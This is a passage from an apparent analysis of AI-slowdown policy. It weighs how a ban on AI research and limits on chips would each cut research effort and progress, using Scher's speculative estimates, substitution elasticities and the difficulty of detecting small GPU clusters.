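The ban would reduce research effort, so researchers couldn't make up for the missing compute. Scher guesses that making such research a crime would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If the exponent on effort in the break-even formula is 0.6, progress would fall to between 6% and 25% of its earlier rate, before counting any loss of compute. With an exponent of 0.3, it would fall to between 25% and 50%.

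The case for the research ban requires only that researchers keep making progress with the compute they have left, even if scarcity doesn't make them more productive. Scher acknowledges that the public evidence doesn't establish how far compute limits AI research. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is close to zero, limits on chips would cause much of the slowdown and a ban would add less. If researchers can easily replace experiments, limits on chips alone would slow progress much less.

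Limits on chips would also make a research ban easier to enforce. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, so researchers could continue small experiments in secret. To check whether a method works at large scale, they would need many more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to find.
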